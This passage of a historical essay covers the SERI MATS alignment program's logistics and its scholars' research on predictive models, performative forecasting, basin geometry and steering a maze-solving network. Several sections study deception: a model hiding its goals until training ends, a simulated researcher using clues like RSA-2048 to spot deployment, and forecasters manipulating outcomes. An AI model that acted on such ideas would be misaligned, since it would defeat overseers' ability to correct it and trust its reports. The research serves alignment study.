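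The follow-up went less well. Scholars were meant to make a conjecture about a concept like this and prove it, which requires one set of properties to assume and another to derive from them. Many scholars found a definition and stopped there, so they had nothing to prove. Wentworth later commented that this was the only workshop he had "qualitatively messed up". He had run it before with people selected differently, who had needed different help.

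The last two weeks dealt with choosing what to work on. In one exercise, scholars looked for the closest real-world comparison to an alignment proposal and considered what they could learn from it. In AI safety via debate, for example, two AIs argue and a person judges, which is a bit like a jury trial. Wentworth thought the mistakes juries make were a pretty bad sign for debate, and Rohan was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best case for it first. Scholars also imagined new measuring instruments for alignment, wrote down everything they knew about the subject, and made research plans for Wentworth to criticise.

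Rohan had a very good experience overall, but he thought that criticism was valuable mostly because Wentworth said interesting things, which people could also find in Wentworth's posts. This slightly weakens the organisers' claim that people learn better from mentors than from reading. Rohan got more from the final question session, for which he had read Wentworth's latest plan closely and prepared his own questions.

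Wentworth agreed that many exercises had needed more time and attention than he gave them. Another participant remembered struggling to finish the same ones. Rohan learned that he preferred theory and writing to experiments. An hour is probably enough to find out whether you like a kind of research, but it isn't enough to become good at it. Other mentors wanted different skills, so training in other streams may have been quite different.

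### The working week in Berkeley

The research phase totaled 320 hours for a full-time scholar in the third cohort, including 8 to 16 hours of meetings with the mentor. Kidd and colleagues also planned two or three seminars and workshops a week, some on "model-building and rationality", and wrote an advanced alignment curriculum.

Between meetings, scholars asked their mentor questions on Slack. In the comments on the call, one reader doubted that people could discuss anything substantial that way. Someone from Lightcone replied that Lightcone's productivity would fall by perhaps 30% if it switched to email, because people who now waited an hour for an answer might wait half a day or longer. Fast answers matter in an eight-week program, where a scholar who gets stuck after Monday's meeting could otherwise lose most of the week.

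The organisers also brought everyone to Berkeley because they thought scholars who shared housing and offices would develop new ideas together. In April 2022 they wrote that they had "already seen promising results" from this in the pilot, but they gave no examples, and the pilot probably had only five scholars by then.

Kidd argued more generally on Into AI Safety that an online careers fair with 300 participants would give him at most 300 meetings, whereas if the same 300 people came to the San Francisco Bay Area, each of them could meet a thousand others. He also argued that experienced researchers are unlikely to join a large online meeting of newcomers but may talk to someone they run into at the office. The interviewer, Jacob Haimes, lives in Colorado and didn't want to move. Kidd suggested that people in this position could visit for about three months and go home with much of the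 benefit.

The arithmetic exaggerates the advantage, since nobody meets a thousand people in eight weeks, but a scholar may only need to meet one right person. Jay Bailey met the collaborator on his next project at Lightcone's offices, where the organisers encouraged scholars to spend time. He wrote in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* that the project would not have happened otherwise. The organisers had listed money, risk, and a lack of contacts and peers as barriers to alignment research. Meetings like Bailey's helped with the lack of contacts, and free housing and a stipend helped with money and risk while the program lasted.

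#### Waiting for a project

Bailey had trained online with Nanda but did not get a place in the in-person part of that stream. He apparently came to Berkeley with Owain Evans instead. He was probably in the third cohort, since he described the work about a year later, after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

He thought MATS was "a great place to be" but that his goal should have been to do good research in a particular area, rather than to get into the program. He recommended MATS to people who already had a clear idea of what they wanted to do.

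While they waited for projects, Bailey and another scholar tested whether OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was better at deceiving when it reasoned step by step before answering. They found that it was, and wrote up the result within a day or two. Bailey was excited by how quickly they had made something interesting. According to *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, Evans then asked them not to publish it because he worried it might help people make AI more capable. Bailey disagreed about the danger but accepted his mentor's decision.

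Bailey later felt free to describe the idea because Apollo Research had shown a better version at the summit. That doesn't prove Evans was too cautious, since he had to decide before he could know what others would publish. Holding back a two-day experiment probably did the field very little harm. The episode affected Bailey more, making him less inclined to start things himself, though he thought he should have been more resilient.

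His experience shows a weakness in giving beginners a mentor's problem to work on. A scholar who arrives without a question depends on the mentor to supply one quickly, and each week of waiting takes an eighth of the time in Berkeley. Scholars who pursue their own ideas while they wait may find that the mentor doesn't want them to continue.

Bailey is much warmer about the program in *Jay Bailey*, a testimonial published by MATS, where he calls it "an excellent environment to get productive work done". The two accounts don't really conflict, since someone can waste part of their time even in an excellent environment. But MATS chose which testimonials to publish, so the essay is more useful to anyone deciding whether to apply.

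In one of the strongest endorsements of MATS, Thomas Larsen estimated that the program had helped him learn about alignment more than three times as fast as he would have alone. He could only guess how much he would have learned that summer without it, but he had attended the second cohort and chose to return for the third.

#### Help from the staff

The organisers planned to give scholars more help from people other than the mentors in winter. Kidd and colleagues promised that staff with technical backgrounds would act as teaching assistants and might help supervise research. The organisers also introduced Scholar Support, in which staff met scholars individually to plan their work and solve problems that were holding them up.

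*How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* explains why Scholar Support staff kept this help separate from evaluation. Mentors supervised the scholars but also influenced who received an extension, so a scholar who was badly stuck had a reason to hide it from the person best able to help. Staff who had no part in that decision might hear about the problem sooner. They couldn't know each agenda as well as its mentor did, but a scholar who was waiting for a project or had lost confidence might not need a specialist.

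Scholar Support was still running in summer 2023, when scholars valued their meetings as equivalent to a grant of $750 to $3,700. The organisers were less sure about the number of seminars. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* set out plans for fewer of them and more help with managing research, although scholars had said they valued the seminars. Two or three seminars a week interrupt research, and even a good talk may not advance a scholar's project.

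Scholars have written little in public about the housing. Sharing a house with colleagues makes it easier to talk about research over dinner but harder to escape a bad working relationship. Kidd has said that MATS put a lot of effort into a community health policy, with rules and support to ensure that participants and mentors feel safe. He considers this one reason the program outlasted many others from 2022, but he didn't say when the policy began.

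Someone had evidently raised the subject of late stipends, because Lang replied that he didn't remember any problems with payment during the third cohort. He was speaking only from his own experience of that winter.

### Visas, exams and other duties

For the second cohort, the organisers told international students that they would enter the United States on a B-1, a visa for short business visits. In the next call, they explained that scholars could apply for one because MATS was "a scientific and educational seminar and independent research program". The wording mattered because B-1 visitors generally can't take a job with an American employer.

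Scholars from countries in the Visa Waiver Program could apply online and get an answer in three days, while a B-1 could take much longer, depending on the country. This difference mattered because the Berkeley phase began ten days after the sprint ended in summer 2022, and about two and a half weeks after training ended in the winter. Someone who needed a B-1 would probably have had to apply before knowing whether they had a place in Berkeley.

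The visa waiver allowed a stay of up to 90 days and the B-1 visa up to 180. Either was long enough for the research phase, which lasted less than eight weeks. But a scholar who entered on the waiver on 3 January would have had to leave by about 2 April, some three weeks before the end of a two-month extension, while a scholar on a B-1 could have stayed for all of it.

The dates also caused problems for students. The second cohort's research phase ran until mid-September. That suited Stanford, where the autumn term starts late in the month, but classes at many American universities start in August. The third cohort's research phase fell in the middle of term for almost everyone. Kidd and colleagues offered to let people start or leave early if they had exams or an early term. Very promising applicants with other commitments could work 20 hours a week in Berkeley, and exceptional ones might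 be able to take part online.

These exceptions helped people the organisers particularly wanted. An ordinary applicant with a job, a child or a visa delay had less room to negotiate. The organisers had set out to help capable people who couldn't take risks, but spending two months in California was difficult for some of them.

### The London extension

After the research phase, some scholars could continue in London. In October 2022 Open Philanthropy funded Conjecture to provide office space and operations support there for "a MATS cohort that started in Berkeley". This must have been the second cohort, since the third had not yet begun. Open Philanthropy made another grant in April 2023 for the next extension. A two-month extension would have been nearly over by then, so Conjecture may have paid some of the costs in advance, or the extension may have lasted longer than planned.

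The organisers didn't explain why they chose London, but the visa rules are a plausible reason. The city also had alignment researchers, and scholars from Britain could go home and keep working with the group.

It isn't clear who went, but Dane Sherburn may have. MATS lists him in an "Autumn 2022 Cohort", which matches the dates of the first extension, and he had studied at Imperial College London. He worked with William Saunders of OpenAI, who was not among the mentors announced for the summer. He also tied for first place with another scholar, Jessica Rumbelow, at a workshop that year. But MATS doesn't say where he spent the autumn.

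After the move to London, scholars with mentors in California were eight hours ahead of them, so they could talk only in the London evening or very early in the Californian morning. The scholars still shared an office, but they had lost some of the chance meetings that had been a reason for going to Berkeley. They might turn to researchers at Conjecture for advice instead.

In June 2023, anonymous critics published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, which described Conjecture as the fiscal sponsor of MATS in London, handling the program's money and legal matters. They thought most of Conjecture's public research fell below the standard of a workshop paper, and that its leaders had too little research experience to be good mentors. They also accused its chief executive of misrepresenting the company to outsiders, but couldn't give details of some incidents because their sources had asked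 for confidentiality. They recommended working at most other AI safety organisations rather than at Conjecture, and asked people in the field to consider how far they wanted to "legitimize" it.

None of the critics' main objections concerned how Conjecture treated MATS scholars. Conjecture could have run a good office even if its research was weak, and the quality of that research mattered much less to scholars who still had their own mentors. The critics' warning is more relevant to anyone who relied on Conjecture for supervision or hoped to work there afterwards.

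The criticisms may also have been too harsh to apply to everyone at Conjecture. It had grown from four people in late 2021 to at least 22, and the critics acknowledged that some researchers had found its work useful. Lee Sharkey, who led some of its interpretability research, left after Conjecture changed its agenda. *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort* lists him as a mentor.

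## Theoretical research by early scholars

In July 2022, three of Hubinger's scholars spent their two-week research sprint on plans for building safe AI. One explained Hubinger's method for judging such plans. The other two, Johannes Treutlein and Arun Jose, examined the idea of using a very capable language model to predict text instead of building an agent that pursues goals. Over the next year, this work led to a long paper with Hubinger and to theorems about when a good predictor has an incentive to be dishonest.

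### Training stories

Hubinger's method requires a "training story" with two parts. The training goal describes, as concretely as possible, the algorithm that designers want a model to run, how they will use the model, and why it would be safe. The training rationale explains why training would produce that algorithm rather than another that scores equally well.

One scholar wrote about the method and applied it to existing proposals, including one to train AI systems in environments that reward cooperation. Nobody seemed to have described what a reliably cooperative system would compute, so this proposal had no real training goal.

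The scholar also suggested "contribution stories" for research that is only part of a plan. These cover how urgent the research is, whether safe AI depends on it, and how much it would also speed up AI in general. The scholar rated tools for seeing inside a model well on the first two points but expected them to bring advanced AI closer. The method came from Hubinger, but the scholar warned that nobody had checked the post's account of his opinions. Among the posts that link to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, this one has a score of 15, compared with 28 for Treutlein's and 60 for Jose's.

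### A predictor instead of an agent

*Training goals for large language models* (Treutlein, 2022) presents only the first half of a training story, the goal. Treutlein wanted a model that estimates how likely different texts are, without trying to influence the world through what it writes.

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Jose, 2022) illustrated how a predictor differs from an agent. If you ask a predictor for a lot of paperclips, it describes someone going to a store and buying them, because that is the most likely thing to happen. An agent trying to get as many paperclips as possible might do something much more drastic.

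To get useful work out of a predictor, people have to condition it, which means giving it some text and having it predict what comes next. Given the first half of a good research paper, a strong enough predictor should write a good second half. Jose's most ambitious suggestion was to give the predictor a description of a world that contains a superhuman alignment researcher, then read what it predicts that researcher would write.

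Treutlein thought that requests like this were more dangerous than modest ones. Suppose a model assigns a one-in-a-million chance to a genuine textbook on solving alignment and a nine-in-a-million chance to a convincing fake. If a prompt then establishes that the textbook exists, there is a 90% chance that the model will write the fake. Small errors in those two estimates would hardly affect its predictions of ordinary text, but they could completely change the textbook. Even a genuine textbook might not help much, because the model could write one from a world in which alignment turned out to be easy.

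He preferred to have the model criticise existing posts, summarise them or expand outlines. Researchers would write better alignment research with its help, train it further on the results, and repeat the process.

#### Why the predictor should be short-sighted

The plan relies on the model being "myopic", meaning that it optimizes only for its next prediction. Treutlein imagined a model that has learned from texts about fruit to prefer the word "banana". A myopic model would write "banana" in the wrong places straight away, and training would correct it. A model that optimizes for future outcomes might avoid doing so during training to keep its preference, then act on it later. Myopia therefore gives training a chance to remove bad goals.

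But Treutlein pointed out that myopia might not last, since a model could be myopic only because it hasn't noticed that it will make more predictions later. Once it notices, it might become deceptive almost immediately. A good predictor of human writing also has to model people who plan and deceive, so it would already have most of what it needs to become such an agent itself. He called this a big problem and didn't claim to have solved it.

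Jose worried that a simulated researcher inside the prediction might suspect it was in a simulation and behave well until it found evidence that people were using its answers. One possible clue would be the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody is known to have factored it. A simulation can't easily invent the right factors, so finding them could give the researcher evidence about the world outside. Jose considered writing in the prompt that someone already knows the factors, but this might damage the simulated researcher's judgement in other ways, and there are far too many possible clues to deal with one at a time.

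#### Credit and reception

Both scholars credited Hubinger's mentorship, but the central idea came from other people. Treutlein attributed the main idea behind his training goal to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, and Jose credited his strategy to a writer called Janus, who had mentored him at AI Safety Camp. The two posts added a fairly thorough list of ways the idea could go wrong.

One commenter on *Training goals for large language models* looked for essays written as if from the future and quickly found a game in which people wrote "Wikipedia Articles from the Future". If asked for a future textbook, a model trained on such text would probably imitate someone pretending to write from the future. Treutlein agreed that prompting alone probably wouldn't work.

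A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* thought some of its conclusions were "too tenuous" without more detailed work. The commenter also asked whether similar prompts would produce similar or radically different advice. Jose expected larger models to be less sensitive to phrasing, based on limited experience with GPT-3. *Simulators*, a much more popular post from September 2022, links to *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, as does a June 2025 post on emergent misalignment.

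### Conditioning predictive models

Adam Jermyn had also been writing about how to get alignment research out of a predictor. Jermyn's *Conditioning generative models with restrictions* referred readers to Treutlein's post for background. One comment there described a dilemma. If the model is allowed to simulate copies of itself, its predictions might start to serve its own goals. But forbidding this would require another way to bring advanced research into the simulated world, and a malicious AI might be the most likely explanation for that research.

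*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., January 2023) is an attempt to work through the whole plan in more than 70 pages. Treutlein was the third of five authors, listed in order of contribution, and Rubi Hudson, another scholar, was the fourth. MATS counts the paper as a result of Treutlein's time in the program, and he said the program had acted as "a matchmaker" between him and Hubinger. The paper was mainly the mentor's project, with scholars contributing, which is close to what the organisers had planned for beginners.

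#### What the cameras can see

Hubinger and colleagues began with an example from earlier work by Paul Christiano and others. An AI predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the correct prediction is still an image of a diamond. Someone who sees only the prediction can't tell whether the diamond is there.

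A language model also has a kind of camera, the process that collected its training text from the internet. People can condition the model only on what this camera could record. For example, they can condition it on an article that claims to solve alignment, but not directly on alignment having been solved.

The model then has to infer what would explain the observation, and the result depends on what other information it has. If people condition it on Hubinger leaving the San Francisco Bay Area, it might infer that he has gone home to his family. If it also had the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might instead infer that there had been an earthquake.

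Hubinger and colleagues tried the method on GPT-3.5. It responded to the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" by writing that there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it wrote an introduction to a report that "presents a full solution". The second answer was only superficially better, since it contained no solution. They acknowledged that they could not know whether it was the model's best attempt. They had also used a model trained further on human feedback, which made the result harder to interpret.

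#### Asking about the future

One could ask a language model for an alignment article from 2050, when researchers will presumably know more about the subject, but Hubinger and colleagues suspected that the models of the time treated text dated in the future as fiction. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they had dates after 2022, even if it had classified the same articles as authentic with earlier dates. However, it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again with the date 2100. It also accepted an article about snow in New York in July. These results are weak evidence about the model's predictions of the future, because it was poor at judging dates in general.

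Developers could train a model on text in chronological order, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. They could also label each document with its date and web address, then ask for a document with a future date. But the future may contain powerful AI systems with bad intentions, and a good predictor would reproduce what they write.

Asking about the present has the opposite problem. A full solution to alignment was very unlikely to appear in 2023, so predicting one would require an unusual explanation, possibly a hostile AI that had tricked everyone. Hubinger and colleagues thought the most promising approach was to predict people doing difficult work in a world without advanced AI. They considered it "highly unsafe" to ask a model to predict itself or another AI.

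This makes Treutlein's earlier plan look riskier. If researchers repeatedly train a model on text it helped write, more and more of what it predicts will be written by an AI. He had suggested arranging models in a strict order, so that each one learns only from earlier models and the first learns only from people. That would prevent an endless loop of models predicting themselves, but the later models would still be predicting AI systems.

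The plan also needs a model that only predicts. Hubinger and colleagues thought this would be easier to get than other kinds of safe AI, because prediction is a simple objective. They were less sure that models trained with human feedback were still just predictors. This doubt has become more important, because developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning to turn language models into agents. As a complete plan for safe AI, it therefore fits the systems people use in 2026 less well than it fitted GPT-3. The work is still useful for thinking about models before this training, and MATS later still listed conditioning predictive models among the interests of Hubinger's stream.

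### Predictions that change their outcomes

Researchers call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it describes. For example, if a trusted forecaster predicts a stock market crash, people may sell their shares and cause one. Treutlein and Jose had both discussed such predictions in July, because a system rewarded for accuracy might learn to choose predictions that make the world easier to predict. Treutlein thought ordinary language model training avoided the most obvious version of the problem, since it scores a model on text that already exists. That reason does not apply to a system rewarded for forecasting the future.

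Treutlein and Hudson worked out some of the mathematics in December 2022, in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*. They then wrote a full paper with two researchers from outside the program. The group presented it at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence as *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023).

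#### How an honest forecaster loses

A scoring rule rewards or penalises a forecaster once the outcome is known. One common rule uses squared error. A forecaster who reports a probability *p* gets a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. If the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term measures how wrong the report is, and the second measures how uncertain the event is, which a forecaster normally can't change. The best report is therefore *p* = *q*. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report always does at least as well as any other, and strictly proper if an honest report always does better. Squared error is strictly proper.

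Now suppose people react to the forecast, and a report of *p* makes the event's true probability 0.3 + 0.5*p*. An honest report must be correct after people react to it, so *p* must equal 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The only solution is 0.6. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, because putting 0.6 into the formula gives 0.6 back.

| Report | True probability after the report | Penalty from being wrong | Penalty from uncertainty | Total expected penalty |
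|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The expected penalty is 0.30 − 0.10*p*, so the forecaster does best by reporting 1, which claims certainty about an event that then has an 80% chance of happening. The report is wrong, but it makes the event more predictable, and this lowers the penalty by more than the error raises it.

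The forecaster's lie is smaller when the true probability reacts less to the report. If a report of *p* makes the true probability 0.48 + 0.2*p*, the honest report is still 0.6, but the forecaster's best report is now about 0.633, which makes the true probability about 0.607.

#### Which scoring rules have this problem?

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule can reward a dishonest forecast when the forecast affects the outcome. Their argument starts with a case where the true probability always equals the reported one. Every report is then honest, but some score better than others. With squared error, for example, confident reports score better because they leave less uncertainty about the outcome. The argument then changes the case slightly, moving the true probability a little way from the report towards a chosen value that scored worse than some other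 report. Only a report of the chosen value is now honest, but if the shift is small enough, the other report still scores better.

To check whether this case was rare, the paper also considers relationships between report and outcome drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones. Except at extremes such as 0 or 1, the best-scoring report is then almost never exactly honest, because honesty is optimal only if the forecaster happens to have nothing to gain from moving the outcome.

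They did find limits on how far the best report can be from the truth. With two outcomes and squared error, the gap is at most the strength of the reaction multiplied by the report's distance from 0.5. In the first example, the strength and the distance are both 0.5, so the limit is 0.25, and the actual gap is 0.20.

For questions with two possible answers, someone who knows how strong the reaction can be can design a scoring rule that makes the gap as small as they like, but the stakes then have to vary enormously. The authors give the example of paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. They proved that every scoring rule with a sufficiently strong guarantee has this drawback. With three or more outcomes, even an impractical rule can't reduce the gap below a certain level, which grows with the strength of the reaction.

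The paper also includes simulations with squared error and five possible outcomes. Of 1,000 runs, each with a random relationship between report and outcome, 948 finished. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the truth was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. This suggests that the problem isn't tiny, but the relationships were random and linear, and nobody knows how closely they resemble how people react to forecasts.

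#### Getting honest predictions another way

The forecaster in the example gains by considering how its report will change the outcome. If training removes that consideration, honest reporting is optimal again. Treutlein and Hudson studied ways to do this in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, and the material later became an appendix to the paper.

The simplest version improves the report while holding the outcome's probability fixed, lets people react to the new report, and repeats. In the first example, a report of 1 leads to a true probability of 0.8. The next report is 0.8, which leads to 0.7, then 0.65, then 0.625. The distance from 0.6 halves each time, so the reports converge to 0.6, the honest answer.

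This doesn't always work. In his July post, Treutlein described training a model to say *n* + 1 whenever it had just said *n*, so its predictions would rise forever. When a process does settle, it may have several honest answers to settle on. Oesterheld and colleagues gave the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run. In their model, publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make the actual probability match it. If the repeated process starts just below 60%, it ends at 10%, and if it starts just above, it ends at 90%. Both final forecasts are honest and have an expected squared error of 0.09, but the bank's customers would strongly prefer 10%.

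Oesterheld and colleagues saw it as an advantage that the starting point determines the outcome, because the AI isn't choosing one to suit itself. I think this is right as far as honesty goes, but people still have to make sure that a good honest answer exists and that the process reaches it. The authors acknowledged that their view of safety was simplistic.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the second cohort's mentors, had earlier proposed a different safeguard. Under his proposal, people usually read the AI's prediction but don't reward it. Occasionally, at random, they ignore the prediction, wait to see what happens, and reward the AI for accuracy. Because the AI can earn a reward only when its prediction had no effect, it learns to predict what would happen without its own influence. Such a prediction may be less useful to people who are about to act on it.

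#### What was new, and what came next

Treutlein and Hudson did most of their work on the paper in SERI MATS. Hubinger mentored both, and Leo Gao also mentored Hudson. Neither mentor was an author, so they probably advised without doing much of the mathematics. Coauthors Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper worked elsewhere. Oesterheld and Treutlein share first authorship.

When Treutlein and Hudson began, they didn't know that machine learning researchers had been studying performative prediction since 2020. After Alexander Pan told them about this work, they added that most results in their December post had analogues in that literature. Earlier researchers had shown that the best-scoring choice and the stable one can differ. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had also shown that proper scoring rules can encourage manipulation, and had suggested rules that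 avoid it in a simpler model.

The scholars missed this literature, which made their work somewhat less original, and someone outside their circle might have pointed them to it sooner. However, the finished paper goes further than the earlier work. It treats honesty as the goal, applies to any strictly proper scoring rule, and shows what changes when there are more than two outcomes. It also passed peer review, which most of the program's early theoretical writing never went through.

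Researchers were still studying the question in 2025, when a major machine learning conference published Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij's *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They suggested forecasting the outcome separately for each value of the variables through which the forecast affects it. For instance, if a doctor's forecast affects a patient only by changing the treatment, the doctor could forecast what will happen with the treatment and what will happen without it, and neither answer would depend on the forecast itself. But Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scoring rules can still fail here, and offered two solutions for particular settings.

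Hudson went on to study a related problem, in which someone uses forecasts to choose an action, and found that several forecasters no longer have an incentive to manipulate the choice if they compete so that one's gain is another's loss. Treutlein started a PhD at Berkeley after the program. Since 2024 he has worked at Anthropic, where he tests alignment methods for weaknesses.

### Broad basins and data compression

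Wentworth's stream took a more mathematical approach to studying what networks learn. Some of his scholars in the second cohort worked on the connection between data compression and broad basins, which are wide regions of parameter values where loss is low. He later had the third cohort measure these regions.

Breadth might be related to compression because a network in a broader basin can be described in fewer bits. Describing a trained network requires specifying its parameters, but only precisely enough to keep the loss within some small amount ε of its minimum. If the acceptable region has volume *V* and the whole space of possible parameters has volume *W*, this takes roughly log₂(*W*/*V*) bits, so doubling the basin's volume saves one bit.

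If the network and a list of its mistakes take fewer bits than the original data, the network has compressed the data, which it can usually do only by finding patterns. Training might also be more likely to end up in a broad basin because it is a bigger target. Together, these ideas could help explain why networks often learn general patterns even when they have enough parameters to memorise every example.

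Researchers usually estimate a basin's volume from the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which scholars also had to compute in Wentworth's exercise. For *d* parameters, the volume is proportional to ε^(*d*/2) divided by the square root of the product of these eigenvalues. But if any eigenvalue is zero, the formula gives an infinite volume, and large networks have many eigenvalues at or near zero.

To see how much this matters, suppose a network has two parameters, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1, and ε is 0.0001.

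| Loss | Non-zero eigenvalues at *a* = *b* = 0 | Area of the basin | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*² + *b*² | 2 | 0.0003 | 13.6 |
| *a*² | 1 | 0.04 | 6.6 |
| *a*²*b*² | 0 | 0.22 | 4.2 |

The Hessian formula works for the first loss but fails for the other two. It gives an infinite area for both of those, although one basin is more than five times as large as the other.

Another difficulty is that networks that compute the same function can have different Hessians. For a common type of artificial neuron, doubling the incoming weights and bias and halving the outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged but changes the Hessian's eigenvalues. A claim that flatter networks generalise better has to account for this, because differences in measured flatness could come only from how the weights are scaled.

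Singular learning theory, an older branch of mathematical statistics, handles the zero eigenvalues by measuring how fast the basin shrinks as ε gets smaller. In the table, the first basin shrinks in proportion to ε and the second in proportion to √ε. The third shrinks even more slowly because of an extra logarithmic factor. These rates remain meaningful when the Hessian formula fails.

Jesse Hoogland helped bring this theory into alignment research after joining the third cohort, in Hubinger's stream rather than Wentworth's. According to MATS, he became interested during the program in how AI systems develop during training. He then helped organise two conferences, including one on singular learning theory and alignment, which led to a research agenda called developmental interpretability. He now runs Timaeus, an organisation that works on both subjects. Research on the mathematics of basins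 has therefore continued beyond the original summer project.

### Larsen and Lifland's overview

Thomas Larsen, who worked with Wentworth that summer, also wrote an overview of technical alignment research with Eli Lifland in 2022. It covers what researchers were working on and why they thought it would help. MATS lists the overview among Larsen's writing from the program, but doesn't credit it to either of his mentors.

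In some ways this was a distillation on a much larger scale. Scholars in the first cohort had each explained one piece of research, whereas Larsen and Lifland had to compare many agendas whose supporters disagreed about what the problem was. It was a sensible project for a newcomer, because it's hard to summarise a dozen research plans without starting to form a view of which ones matter. Applicants to the third cohort, who had 17 mentors to choose from, could also use such a guide before committing months to one agenda.

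Newcomers writing an overview can report what a group says it is doing more easily than they can judge whether the approach will work. An overview also dates quickly. By January 2023 Hubinger had moved from MIRI to Anthropic, and Conjecture and Nanda later changed their approaches. By 2026 the overview was more useful as a record of what people in the field believed in 2022 than as a guide to choosing a project.

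Larsen later moved away from technical research. After working at MIRI, he founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and he is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project.

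## Experiments by early scholars

While some scholars worked on theories of what AI systems might do, others ran experiments on small networks to learn how they worked. Two of the resulting papers credit SERI MATS in their acknowledgements. One, from the third cohort, helped establish a popular method for steering language models. The other came from the second cohort's extension, and researchers have argued about its main finding ever since.

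### A mouse that sometimes ignored the cheese

In early 2023, Alex Turner and two scholars in his stream, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, tested his idea that a trained system has many goals that depend on context. They used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. It had 3.5 million parameters and received each maze as a small colour image.

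*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes found it and sometimes walked past it towards the top-right corner. The researchers tried to predict which would happen, using 5,239 mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate.

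Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, and from the decision square to the cheese both in a straight line and along the path. The straight-line distance mattered even after allowing for path length. This is odd, because walls make straight-line distance a poor guide to how soon the mouse can reach its reward. Turner had predicted it because he expected nearby cheese to trigger cheese-seeking.

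This supports his view that the network's behaviour depends on context, but it doesn't identify all of the network's goals. The team had expected to find one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and at first treated mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. Then they realised that the mouse sometimes went to neither.

#### Subtracting the cheese

As a network processes a picture, it computes layers of numbers called activations. Turner's first idea for editing them was very simple:

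1. Put the mouse at the start of a maze and record the 32,768 activations at a layer about halfway through the network.
2. Remove the cheese from the picture and record them again.
3. Subtract the second set from the first to get a "cheese vector".
4. Let the mouse move through the maze, subtracting this vector from the activations at every step.

The edit must work at the starting square. If the activations there are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector is (1, 1), and subtracting it from (1, 3) gives (0, 2). But the activations change as the mouse moves, so the same subtraction may not make sense at other squares.

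Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. The team's original post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, also reports that adding random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent. The cheese vector therefore had a more specific effect than damaging the network.

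However, adding the vector had almost no effect, and a vector from one maze usually failed in another. Grietzer suggested that subtracting a vector hid the cheese at one particular place in the picture. If so, it should work in another maze with the cheese in the same place, and it did. The mouse then often behaved exactly as if there were no cheese.

#### Moving the target

Grietzer then looked through the 128 grids of numbers, or channels, that make up this layer. In channel 55, the positive numbers appeared wherever the cheese was in the maze. The team found ten more channels like it. When they set a single number in channel 55 to 5.5, the mouse often went to the part of the maze matching that number's position instead of to the cheese.

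They checked what these channels did by replacing their activations with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and in 40% when the cheese was somewhere else. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, along with something else that affects behaviour.

An earlier version of this test was less convincing. Averaged over whole mazes, the mouse's probabilities of moving in each direction changed by 1.26% with the cheese in a different place and 0.88% with it in the same place. Turner had expected a bigger difference. The team suspected that averaging obscured large changes at a few important squares, and the test in the paper measured the effect at one such square. Changing the measure after a disappointing result calls for some caution, but the team had given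 a good reason for the change.

Their control of the mouse was also limited. On 13-by-13 mazes, the mouse's typical probability of taking the right step toward a chosen square averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only 2.6% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have tracked it in other ways that the team hadn't found.

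One commenter asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only represent where the cheese was. Turner replied that a motivation has to be made of simple operations like this one, and that changing the represented location of the cheese counts as redirecting the mouse's motivation. The distinction hardly matters for controlling a mouse, but it matters much more for a dangerous AI system. An edit that only hides the object of a goal leaves the goal in place, so the system could start pursuing it again if the edit stops working.

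### From the maze to language models

The team proposed in its post that similar edits might change a language model's values. Someone could record the model's activations on a text that prompts a nice answer and on one that prompts a nasty answer, then add the difference, a "niceness vector", whenever the model writes. The team also considered whether people could subtract deception, and wrote "Probably not. But maybe."

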